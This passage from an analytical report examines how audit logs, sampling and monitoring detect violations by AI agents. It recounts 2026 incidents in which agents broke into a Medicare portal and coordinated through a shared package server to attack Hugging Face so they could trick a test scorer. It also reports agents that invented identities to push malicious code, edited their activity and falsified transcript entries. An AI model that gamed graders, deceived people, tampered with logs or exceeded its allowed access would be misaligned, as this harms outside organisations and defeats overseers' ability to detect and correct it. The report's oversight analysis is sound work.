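The logging format that Sharif submitted to the IETF has a similar gap. Each record must contain eleven fields, including the agent's identity, the type of action and its outcome, but none is for approval. An optional field covers cases in which a person intervened or overrode the agent. For each tool call, the format also requires a hash of the parameters rather than the parameters themselves, which keeps personal data out of the log. An auditor who has a copy of the payment order can hash it and confirm that it matches. With only the log, she can't see the amount or the payee, so she can't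 check a spending limit.

The proposition applies to what the paper calls structural policies, which software can check from the fields in a record. For a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer, someone has to read the email and judge it, even if the log contains the full text.

### Tests of agent software

*Auditable Agents* supports its case with three pieces of evidence, all from its authors' own tools. The first comes from Agent Audit, a program that inspects source code without running it. Its report on six prominent open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, listed 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical. Almost two thirds concerned tools that accept input from the language model without checking it. The paper argues that software with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

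The 617 findings are therefore indirect evidence, since a program with an unchecked input may still log approvals. The number of real flaws may also be smaller than 617, although the paper calls its measurement a lower bound. Only 134 of the findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier. When a later version of the tool scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting marked 615 of the 680 findings as probable false alarms. Many of those 615 concerned privileges that OpenClaw gives its extensions on purpose, so the false alarm rate may well be lower for the six projects.

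The second piece of evidence, the 8.3-millisecond overhead mentioned in the first section, comes from Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. Aegis intercepts each call, checks it against the operator's rules, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It records the tool, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision, and keeps approvals and blocked attempts as separate events. In that test of 1,000 consecutive calls, the delay was at most about 23 milliseconds for 99% of them, while a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond.

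Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a set the researchers compiled, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. These are small tests, and they don't show that the record is complete. Aegis records only the calls that pass through it. If an agent is allowed to run scripts, the log will contain the command that started a script but not necessarily everything the script did. Aegis is also more reliable at identifying the agent that made a call than at identifying the people and agents who passed the task down to that agent.

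In the third test, the researchers tried to work out which agent had done what when no log survived. Their method, implicit execution tracing, slightly shifts each agent's choice of words in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor who holds the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a joint text. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent. In a harder test with every agent identifier removed, it scored between 21.5% and 24.5% on agent-level attribution, compared with at most 4.2% for the alternatives.

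An organisation could not fairly blame anyone based on a method that fails three times out of four. The method can sometimes recover authorship, but it can't show whether a manager approved a payment, and someone has to install it before the agents start work. Nian and colleagues accept these limits and do not present the method as a substitute for logging. They have not yet fully audited a working system with known violations, which would be the most direct test of their framework.

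### Noticing a gap

Auditors have long relied on numbering to find missing entries. If a bookkeeper has invoices 101 to 125 but no invoice 117, someone has to explain where it went. This works only if whatever performs the action also numbers it. For example, if a payment service numbers each payment it makes, a log that contains payments 5031, 5032 and 5034 is missing 5033. If a logging program instead numbers entries as they arrive, a payment that bypasses the program never gets a number and leaves no gap. The auditor also needs the payment service's latest number, or she won't notice payments missing from the end of the log.

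Numbers don't help when a whole phase is absent. If a log has no approval entries for a task, the agent may have skipped the approval, or the approval software may have failed to report it. Nian and colleagues point out that their coverage measure can't distinguish these cases. They suggest marking the start and end of every phase, though they treat this as an open problem. With such markers, a log could show that the approval phase began at 10:03 and ended at 10:04 without a request to the manager. A start marker with no end marker would mean that the software crashed or the log lost entries.

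Sharif applies the same idea to whole sessions, which begin with an opening record and end with a closing one, so an auditor can recognise a session that breaks off early. The auditor can't detect a session whose software never wrote an opening record. That requires a record that somebody else kept, such as the calendar service's in the previous section.

A Danish tax experiment provides field evidence on the value of a second record. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analysed a representative sample of over 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. Danish employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the authority, which can compare those reports with what each taxpayer declares. The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party had reported,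 but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported, such as earnings from self-employment.

The following year, the authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Both the letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on the income they declared that third parties also reported, where there was little evasion to prevent. Kleven and colleagues conclude that people pay mainly because third-party records make them unable to cheat, rather than because they are unwilling to cheat.

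The experiment randomized audits and letters but not types of income, and self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways. The auditors also can't have found all the cash payments that left no trace, so the true difference in evasion is probably larger than the measured one. The result also depends on the third party's independence, because an employer and an employee who agree on cash wages can keep them out of both records. For the same reason, an outside bank's list of payments is a better check on an AI agent's log than a list from another program that the agent's operator controls.

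### Common gaps

Many organisations have incomplete records because their staff use unapproved AI tools, a practice known as shadow AI. If an employee pastes a contract into a chatbot through her private account, the company's document system may record that she opened the contract but will not record the chat. The clearest remaining trace is often the firewall's list of connections to AI services. Brandy Wityak, who works on such incidents at the security company LevelBlue, says in Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* that this list is often gone by the time her team arrives. Systems overwrite logs after a limited period, so a record that was complete on the day of the incident may be incomplete when someone asks for it.

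Wityak also describes clients who believed they had logs and reported three days later that they couldn't find them or had never stored them. Some thought they were logging certain events but weren't. She gives no figures, and companies that call in her team already have a problem, so her account does not show how common this is. It does suggest a simple precaution, which is for an organisation to carry out a harmless action that its rules cover, look for the entry in the log, and look again after a few months.

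Approved products can also leave gaps in the audit record. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, the security researcher Zack Korman found in July 2025 that Microsoft 365 Copilot could read and summarise a file for a user without leaving an audit entry. Microsoft reportedly rated the flaw "important", fixed it on 17 August, and chose not to notify customers. Tony Redmond (2025), in *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, describes the problem slightly differently, as audit records that were missing data about files. He writes that after the fix, the records list the files Copilot consulted to answer a prompt.

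These descriptions match the two measures above, a missing action and a missing field. Either way, an investigator who searched the log for a confidential file would not have found that someone had read it through Copilot. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) classifies the case as an AI incident because it weakened organisations' ability to detect unauthorised access. The fix improves only later records. In earlier records, the absence of an entry is poor evidence that nobody used Copilot to read a file, and a customer who never heard of the flaw has no reason to doubt the log.

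### What European law requires

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Many systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement are high-risk under the Act, but the invoice agent described above probably would not be. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it once it is on the market, and monitoring its operation by the organisation that uses it. Completeness therefore depends on purpose, much as it does in the definition at the start of this section, but developers have to work out which events matter.

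The Act lists what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end times of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, presents much the same list as the minimum for every high-risk system, which is more than the law requires.

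Two other articles cover how long logs must be kept. Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, applies to providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. They must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Six months is short for some disputes. A rejected job applicant who learns after eight months that a hiring system may have discriminated against her could find that the provider and the deployer have both deleted the log. Whether that was lawful would depend on what period suits a hiring system, which the Act doesn't specify.

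None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit, and in August 2027 for AI in products covered by the other EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An amending regulation postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the first deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, puts the delays at 16 and 12 months respectively.

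Developers also lack an agreed technical standard. The Act does not prescribe a log format, and a post on the developer site DEV, *EU AI Act Article 12 takes effect August 2* (2026), reports that no ISO standard for such logging was final as of May. The date in its title is the deadline from before the postponement. Sharif wrote his proposal to fill this gap, but it wrongly states that Article 12(2) requires logging to conform to recognised standards. He submitted it individually, without the IETF's endorsement, and that version was due to expire on 29 September 2026.

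Expert guidance goes further than the law. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, see regulators converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive enough to reconstruct an agent's chain of decisions. Article 12 explicitly requires automatic recording but does not mention tamper-evidence. The report advises developers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software is responsible, under the report's advice, for keeping their trails consistent. Following this advice would fill many of the gaps in context that Nian and colleagues describe, but it would also mean storing much more sensitive data. The list does not mention approvals, so a developer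 could log everything on it and still be unable to show whether the manager approved the £4,000 payment.

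## From a record to detection in time

Suppose the company with the invoice agent fixes its log so that each entry records the payment's amount, its payee and whether the manager approved it. An unapproved payment is now detectable, but someone still has to read the entry and notice that the approval is missing.

The chance of detecting a single violation through a log is therefore a product of three probabilities:

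P(detection) = P(the log contains it) × P(someone reviews the entry) × P(the reviewer recognises it)

The chance of review applies only to logged violations, and the chance of recognition only to reviewed ones. If the log captures 95% of violations, staff review 5% of its entries, and they recognise 80% of the violations they review, they detect 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 3.8% of all violations. A perfect log would raise this to 4%, while reviewing 10% of entries with the original log would raise it to 7.6%. A product of probabilities can't be larger than the smallest of them, so a company that reviews one entry in twenty will detect at most 5% of violations this way, however good its log is.

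Recognition often depends on information that isn't in the log. An auditor who reads that Dr Reed opened file 358 in an emergency will see nothing wrong unless he asks the ward whether there was an emergency. People who know the procedure can also lower each of the probabilities by using a program that doesn't write to the log, keeping a payment below the amount that triggers a review, or typing a plausible reason.

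### What a small sample finds

Reading every entry takes a lot of staff time, so auditors often check a random sample. If they review 5% of entries and recognise every violation they see, they have a 5% chance of finding a single violation. If there are twenty violations, each has a 95% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that all twenty escape is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and the auditors have about a 64% chance of finding at least one.

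Random sampling suits small abuses that people repeat, but it usually misses a single grave one. If a hospital reviews a random 5% of its log entries, it will catch a receptionist who looks up a neighbour's file once a week at about the twentieth lookup on average, after some five months. A colleague who copies the whole patient database once, on his last day, has a 95% chance of getting away with it. To have a 95% chance of finding his copy, the hospital would have to review 95% of its entries.

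Auditors can improve the odds by reviewing every bulk copy and only 5% of ordinary lookups. A company might likewise review every payment above £10,000 and 5% of the rest. An employee who wants to steal £12,000 can then split it into three payments of £4,000, but the auditors still have about a 14% chance of reviewing at least one of them. The method works only if auditors can tell from the log which actions are serious. If an agent deletes the last backup of a database, the entry may look like that of any other deleted file.

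The 64% figure also assumes that the auditors pick each entry independently. If they pick whole days at random, and the receptionist made all twenty lookups in one afternoon, their chance of finding her falls back to 5%. A reviewer's mistakes can also be correlated, since a reviewer who accepts "checking appointment details" as a reason once will probably accept it all twenty times.

### A thousand false alarms

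Software can read every entry, and AI models can now read long transcripts of what agents did, so reviews no longer have to rely on samples. But reading everything makes problems harder to recognize, because the reviewer has many more chances to mistake a harmless action for a problem.

Suppose a log records a million actions, ten of which are violations. An automatic reviewer catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of permitted actions.

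| | Number of actions | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 10 | about 10 |
| Permitted actions | 999,990 | about 1,000 |

The reviewer is right about 99.9% of the actions it reads, but only about one in a hundred of its alarms is real. Violations are so rare that even a tiny error rate on the other actions produces far more false alarms than real ones. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes about 168 hours, or more than four working weeks.

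Few organisations have that time. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) notes that human auditors often can't investigate all potential violations, and that commercial audit tools therefore offer rules of thumb for where to look. When staff time is limited, a less sensitive reviewer can help staff find more violations. If the staff can check 100 alarms, with the reviewer above they check about a tenth of the list and find, on average, one violation. A reviewer that catches only 80% of violations but wrongly flags only 0.01% of permitted actions produces about 108 alarms, eight of them real. The staff can check nearly all of these and find about seven violations.

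The stricter reviewer still misses two violations, which matters if either is serious. The organisation could instead pass the thousand alarms to another automatic reviewer with the same error rates. If the two made their mistakes independently, about ten real alarms and one false one would remain. In practice, if one program flags a harmless action, such as a night-time download by a doctor on call, the other is likely to flag it too, so the gain will be smaller.

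### Why audits should be unpredictable

So far we have assumed that violations are spread randomly through the log, but people who break rules on purpose pay attention to when and where auditors look. If a hospital checks only the first week of each month, an employee curious about a patient's record will wait until the second week to open it.

Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may break a rule. Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir surveyed the theory in *Inspection Games* (2002), with applications that include arms control and accounting. In a simple version, an employee gains *g* from a violation that goes undetected and loses *f* if an audit catches her. If the hospital audits with probability *p*, her expected result is

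(1 − p) × g − p × f

Her expected gain from breaking the rule is zero when p = g / (g + f). With a gain of £1,000 and a loss of £9,000, that threshold is 10%, and she expects to lose only if the chance of an audit is higher. This assumes that an audit always detects the violation. If it does so only 80% of the time, the threshold rises to 12.5%.

Neither side can stick to a fixed choice in this game. If the hospital always audits, the employee complies, and the hospital has little reason to keep paying for audits. If it stops, she starts breaking the rule. The only stable outcome is for both to act at random with certain probabilities, which means that some violations continue. Avenhaus and his colleagues explain that the inspector does better by publicly committing to an audit probability. If the hospital credibly announces that it will audit slightly more than 10% of the time, the employee's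 best response is to comply. The hospital must still keep secret which days it will audit.

The hospital must also decide how to divide its audits. Suppose its only auditor can examine the log for one group of files each week, and an employee who is caught loses £9,000. The gains below are invented.

| Files | Gain from an undetected violation | Weekly chance of an audit at which the gain disappears |
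|---|---|---|
| Famous patients | £6,000 | 40% |
| Colleagues | £3,000 | 25% |
| Other patients | £1,000 | 10% |

The required chances add up to 75%, so one auditor is enough, with time to spare. But if she divides her time equally among the three groups, she examines each one 33% of the time. An employee who reads a famous patient's file can then expect a profit of £1,000, while the auditor spends more time than necessary on the other two groups. If an employee who is caught lost only £3,000, the required chances would add up to about 142%, and she could not remove the temptation in all three groups however she divided her time.

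*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) deals with this case by letting the organisation choose the punishment as well as the audit probabilities. It extends security games, which researchers had used to plan how a few guards should protect several targets. In the model, heavier punishment also harms the organisation, so it can't just set the harshest penalty. Choosing both at once is mathematically difficult because the expected punishment is the product of two unknowns. The paper's algorithm finds a solution as close to the best one as the user wants.

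Real auditors also can't always move to where they would be most useful. In *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources*, a manager may be allowed to audit only the people who report directly to her. If her department has few temptations, she can't use her spare hours to audit another department. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) considers many people or programs with different interests, all responding to one audit plan. Their behaviour can settle into more than one stable pattern, so the paper chooses the plan that performs best under the worst of these patterns for the auditor.

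These models need estimates of what each violation is worth to the person committing it, and a hospital can only guess what a newspaper would pay for a file. They also assume that people respond to the odds of being caught, and whether they do is a question about deterrence. The advice against predictable audits doesn't depend on those estimates or that assumption, because a fixed schedule leaves known gaps that people can use without ever calculating an expected gain.

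### A deadline that follows the harm

Guaranteed detection includes a stated time, which someone has to choose. Nuclear inspectors have worked on this question for half a century. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert civil nuclear material, which means secretly taking it for weapons or other undeclared purposes. The IAEA bases its agreements with these countries on its 1972 document *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153).

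Paragraph 28 sets the objective, which *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". The paragraph adds that the risk of early detection should deter countries from trying, and it also covers diversion "for purposes unknown". As an early IAEA article explains, inspectors therefore need to show only that material is missing, not that anyone is building a bomb. This makes a violation much easier to recognise.

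The agency then had to quantify "significant" and "timely". A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in processing. The article gives it as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, which needs much more work before it can be used in a weapon, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235.

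For timeliness, the agency began with the conversion time, the time a country would need to turn a material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate assumes a prepared opponent, who has already built the necessary plant and tested the other components. The agency's traditional goals follow these times roughly:

| Material | Approximate conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Days to weeks | One month |
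| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | One to three months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | Three to twelve months | One year |

If inspectors detect missing plutonium only after it has been made into a bomb, it is too late for other governments to prevent it. That is why the detection goals are based on how long a bomb takes to make. But a prepared country could shape plutonium metal into bomb parts in about ten days, so inspectors could meet the one-month goal and still arrive too late.

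A goal of this kind also limits the time between reviews. If inspectors visit every 25 days and need five days to analyse their measurements, a diversion just after one visit goes undetected for 30 days. A hospital that wants to find false emergencies within 30 days and needs five days to review its break-glass log must start a review at least every 25 days.

The IAEA treats the probability of detection as a separate technical objective, alongside the significant quantity and timely detection. This is sensible because an inspector may work quickly and still miss things. Roberts writes in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the agency lacks the resources to meet these goals at every facility, and that they require calculations for hundreds of sites with very low risk. The agency has therefore been moving towards judging each country as a whole. *Timely Detection Under the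 State-level Concept* (Larrimore, 2012) describes this as a change in how the agency carries out an objective that had guided it for 40 years.

Roberts finds little evidence that the IAEA has prevented a diversion through timely detection. Inspections may still deter countries that expect to be caught, and nobody can count attempts that didn't happen. But the IAEA itself has said that deterrence matters in very few cases, if any, so the lack of diversions at inspected sites is weak evidence that inspections prevented them.

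### An hour after the alert

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It deliberately left the agents connected to the internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

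In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert it had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Infosecurity Magazine presents this as an example of the value of visibility. AISI responded quickly to the alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, up to three days earlier.

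The alert also depended on the agent's choice to use Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the project. If it had found another way, the general security monitoring might have had nothing unusual to flag. AISI says it had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran, and that such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

Random checks would have been a poor substitute. If a reviewer had picked six of the 122 runs, about 5%, and recognised every problem in them, the chance of finding at least one of the ten bad runs would have been about 41%. Any particular run, such as the one with the malicious code proposal, would have had a 5% chance of being picked. AISI had the transcripts and, once it knew something was wrong, searched all of them with automated scanning and expert readers.

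The nuclear inspectors' way of setting a deadline fits this case well. Malicious code in an open-source project can reach users only after a maintainer accepts it, so detection was timely if it came before then. Here the maintainer's refusal protected users, and AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions as they happen, and is checking past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. Blocking an action is prevention, so AISI no longer intends to rely only on later review.

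### Twelve weeks to report a breach

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an experimental internal model a research question about government spending on skin medicines in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model had trouble finding the figures, and on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) it found a way into the non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, the model ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files, but did not access anyone's medical records.

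Emails and messages that a minister later released to parliament allow a fairly exact timeline. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets it out in Australian time:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
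| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI had a record of what its model did, so it could have detected the breach from the first day. Nobody recognised it until a separate incident, the July intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, led OpenAI to search billions of its earlier runs. The review has since grown to around 50 petabytes of data, and AI models do much of the reading on some 7,000 processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Few organisations could afford a search on that scale.

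The portal's owner did no better at detecting the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the inquiry that Services Australia might not have discovered it without the company's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had failed to detect the breach. Having two organisations that could detect a breach helps only if at least one of them is checking for it.

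Another four weeks passed between OpenAI's discovery and its email. The company said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A company that reports every suspicion at once will send out many false alarms. But this flaw let an outsider run commands on a government server without a password, and the server's owner could not begin to repair it without knowing about it. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned to notify people even when it has only partial information.

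The email then went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it waited almost 36 hours for the daily check. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A deadline for detection alone would not have covered any of these delays, so an organisation has to measure the time until someone who can act knows what happened.

A reviewer can also find the right run and still not recognise everything in it. The account was still not final after four weeks of checking. The email said that OpenAI had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, such as passwords or keys, but the company's public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

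The damage seems to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as calling the impact "relatively minor", and the portal held statistics rather than patient files. If it had held patient files, even the AISI team's response time might have been too slow, because the model could have read them within minutes of getting in.

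OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the access and paged staff for urgent review. This is the company's judgement of its own system, and an alert is useful only if someone acts on it. By 26 May, an internal team had noticed that models in a different set of tests were reaching the open internet. OpenAI later conceded that such signals could have prompted an earlier response, as Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

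## An investigation from records: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The intrusion that prompted OpenAI to search its old runs also gave outsiders a chance to reconstruct what AI agents had done from the records they left. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. But the agents shared an internal server that supplied software packages, and they found that they could leave messages for one another on it. Roughly 1,200 agents used the server as a message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

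In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, nine days after the first break-in, although its systems had been recording the agents' actions all along. It announced the finding the next day.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited two outside organisations to examine the agents' behaviour: METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

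They had two main sources. The first was a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries. Agents had cut large files into hundreds or thousands of entries each, so the copy came to just over 70,000 messages and files after reassembly. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if each were only one million tokens (roughly 750,000 words), a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and more than thirty working years to read them all. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. They estimate that the agents used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

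### Putting the actions in order

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them in the time available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and assumed the steps between two such moments were evenly spaced. Suppose a transcript shows 10:00 at step 200 and 10:30 at step 260. At half a minute per step, the estimate for step 220 is 10:10. But if step 201 was a slow command that took twenty minutes, step 220 happened at about 10:23, and the estimate is 13 minutes early.

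To test the method, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, half the estimates were within 12 seconds, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the estimates are worse where there are few of them. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the investigators' estimates were within a few minutes of them. The estimates are accurate enough to follow an attack over several days, but not to determine which of two agents acted first within the same minute.

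The investigators then matched messages on the board to the agents that wrote and read them, so they could follow a discovery from one agent to the next. This is the sequence they established, in UTC:

- On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task set up the main board and later asked there for help. Three hours after that first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.
- On the morning of 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face logins that people had left exposed on the internet, and posted them.
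- At about 04:40 on 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to release private data. Hundreds of agents joined the attack over the following hours, and by the afternoon one of them could run its own commands on Hugging Face's systems.
- At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including every main coordinator of the attack. The investigators don't know why.
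- On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the rest.

OpenAI's list of events puts the first release of private data at 04:38, within minutes of the investigators' time. This agreement is encouraging, but the two accounts are not fully independent, because Wijk and colleagues used timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details. The investigators also mention only two logins that the agent found, while OpenAI counts 14.

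Motive was harder to establish. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the agents had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing tasks they could not solve. To check this, they had an AI reviewer classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30.

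The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail, and the two motives overlap, since another agent's transcript might reveal both an answer and something about the scorer. OpenAI still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Its figures are better evidence of why the agents went looking at all, because they don't depend on interpreting an agent's reasoning. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

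### Were the transcripts faithful?

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts because the agents wrongly expected an automatic scorer to read them. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. A hash chain would not have caught these entries because they were already false when recorded.

OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see." This appears to conflict with the investigators' account, because the transcripts OpenAI gave them as the record of what the agents did contained some false entries. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different log, but OpenAI does not say that they do. The investigators could not ask about this because they did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. They guess that a scorer checking for cheating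 would have read transcripts like the ones they had. OpenAI could settle the question by stating which log its monitors read and comparing it with the affected transcripts.

The 7% is probably an underestimate. It is based on 96 transcripts that an automatic search found, and the investigators know of at least one case the search missed. They looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none. They argue that if agents had learned to erase all trace of their tampering, the investigators should also have found some partly successful attempts. This argument is reasonable, but it is weak evidence against tampering designed to leave no trace.

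The message board could have been altered before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because agents had by then gained administrator control over the system that ran the server. The investigators found that agents had tried before 13 July to delete or edit messages and failed. They consider significant changes unlikely, but cannot rule them out because they had no transcripts from 19 July, when deletion would have been much easier.

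### What was missing

During the first visit, OpenAI provided a set of about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators randomly sampled messages from the board, found 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for their authors in the set. Only three were there. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

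For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It searched the ExploitGym transcripts of the two models involved, from 7 to 13 July, and provided every one that mentioned the board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. They discovered the falsified entries only on this visit. A report based on the first two visits would have overstated the transcripts' reliability.

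The investigators tested the larger set by picking 100 random messages and having an AI agent search for the source of each. It found the exact action that produced the message in 93 cases and only the probable author in six more. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of activity on the board. That is slightly too confident, because with one failure in a sample of 100, the true share could be as low as about 95%. They estimate that the transcripts record a little over 90% of the activity. Some of the rest was lost when an agent's test environment reset itself and erased its recent history, and some transcripts end early.

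This test would miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the board, because both the sample and the transcripts come from the board. Agents also passed files to one another through outside services. The investigators' searches suggest that only a small part of the communication took place there, but they searched the same transcripts. Checking the transcripts action by action against Hugging Face's own server logs would be a stronger test, because an agent that never used the board might still have left a trace in those logs. Even that could not prove the account complete, since the logs may have gaps too.

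The period OpenAI chose, 26 June to 13 July, also left out some of the agents' activity. Agents had been using improvised message boards during training since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. Nearly all the transcripts are from 7 July or later. OpenAI had replaced the package server on 6 July, which removed the messages on the earlier board. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the change.

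### Reviewers that made mistakes

The AI agents that read the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Wijk and colleagues call the agents "often unreliable" and say their judgement was significantly worse than that of human researchers. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was too much to check thoroughly.

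Some mistakes favoured the agents under investigation. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and gave the change a harmless-looking description. The AI reviewer's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI reviewer look at the case, it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

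GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators estimate that about 5% of the attacking agents ran on it and the rest on an internal OpenAI research model. They did not catch an AI reviewer lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if one had. A model from another developer could have been a partly independent check, though it might well have made some of the same mistakes, and OpenAI would have had to let it read confidential transcripts.

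The investigators ran twelve automatic searches over the full set of transcripts, each for a different behaviour. A search for agents that considered warning a human returned ten results, few enough to check by hand, of which between three and six were real. Another search produced the figure of about 700 attackers, but nobody read all of those very long transcripts to confirm it. The figure is good evidence that hundreds of agents took part, but the exact number is less certain than the coverage suggested. The investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from several other searches.

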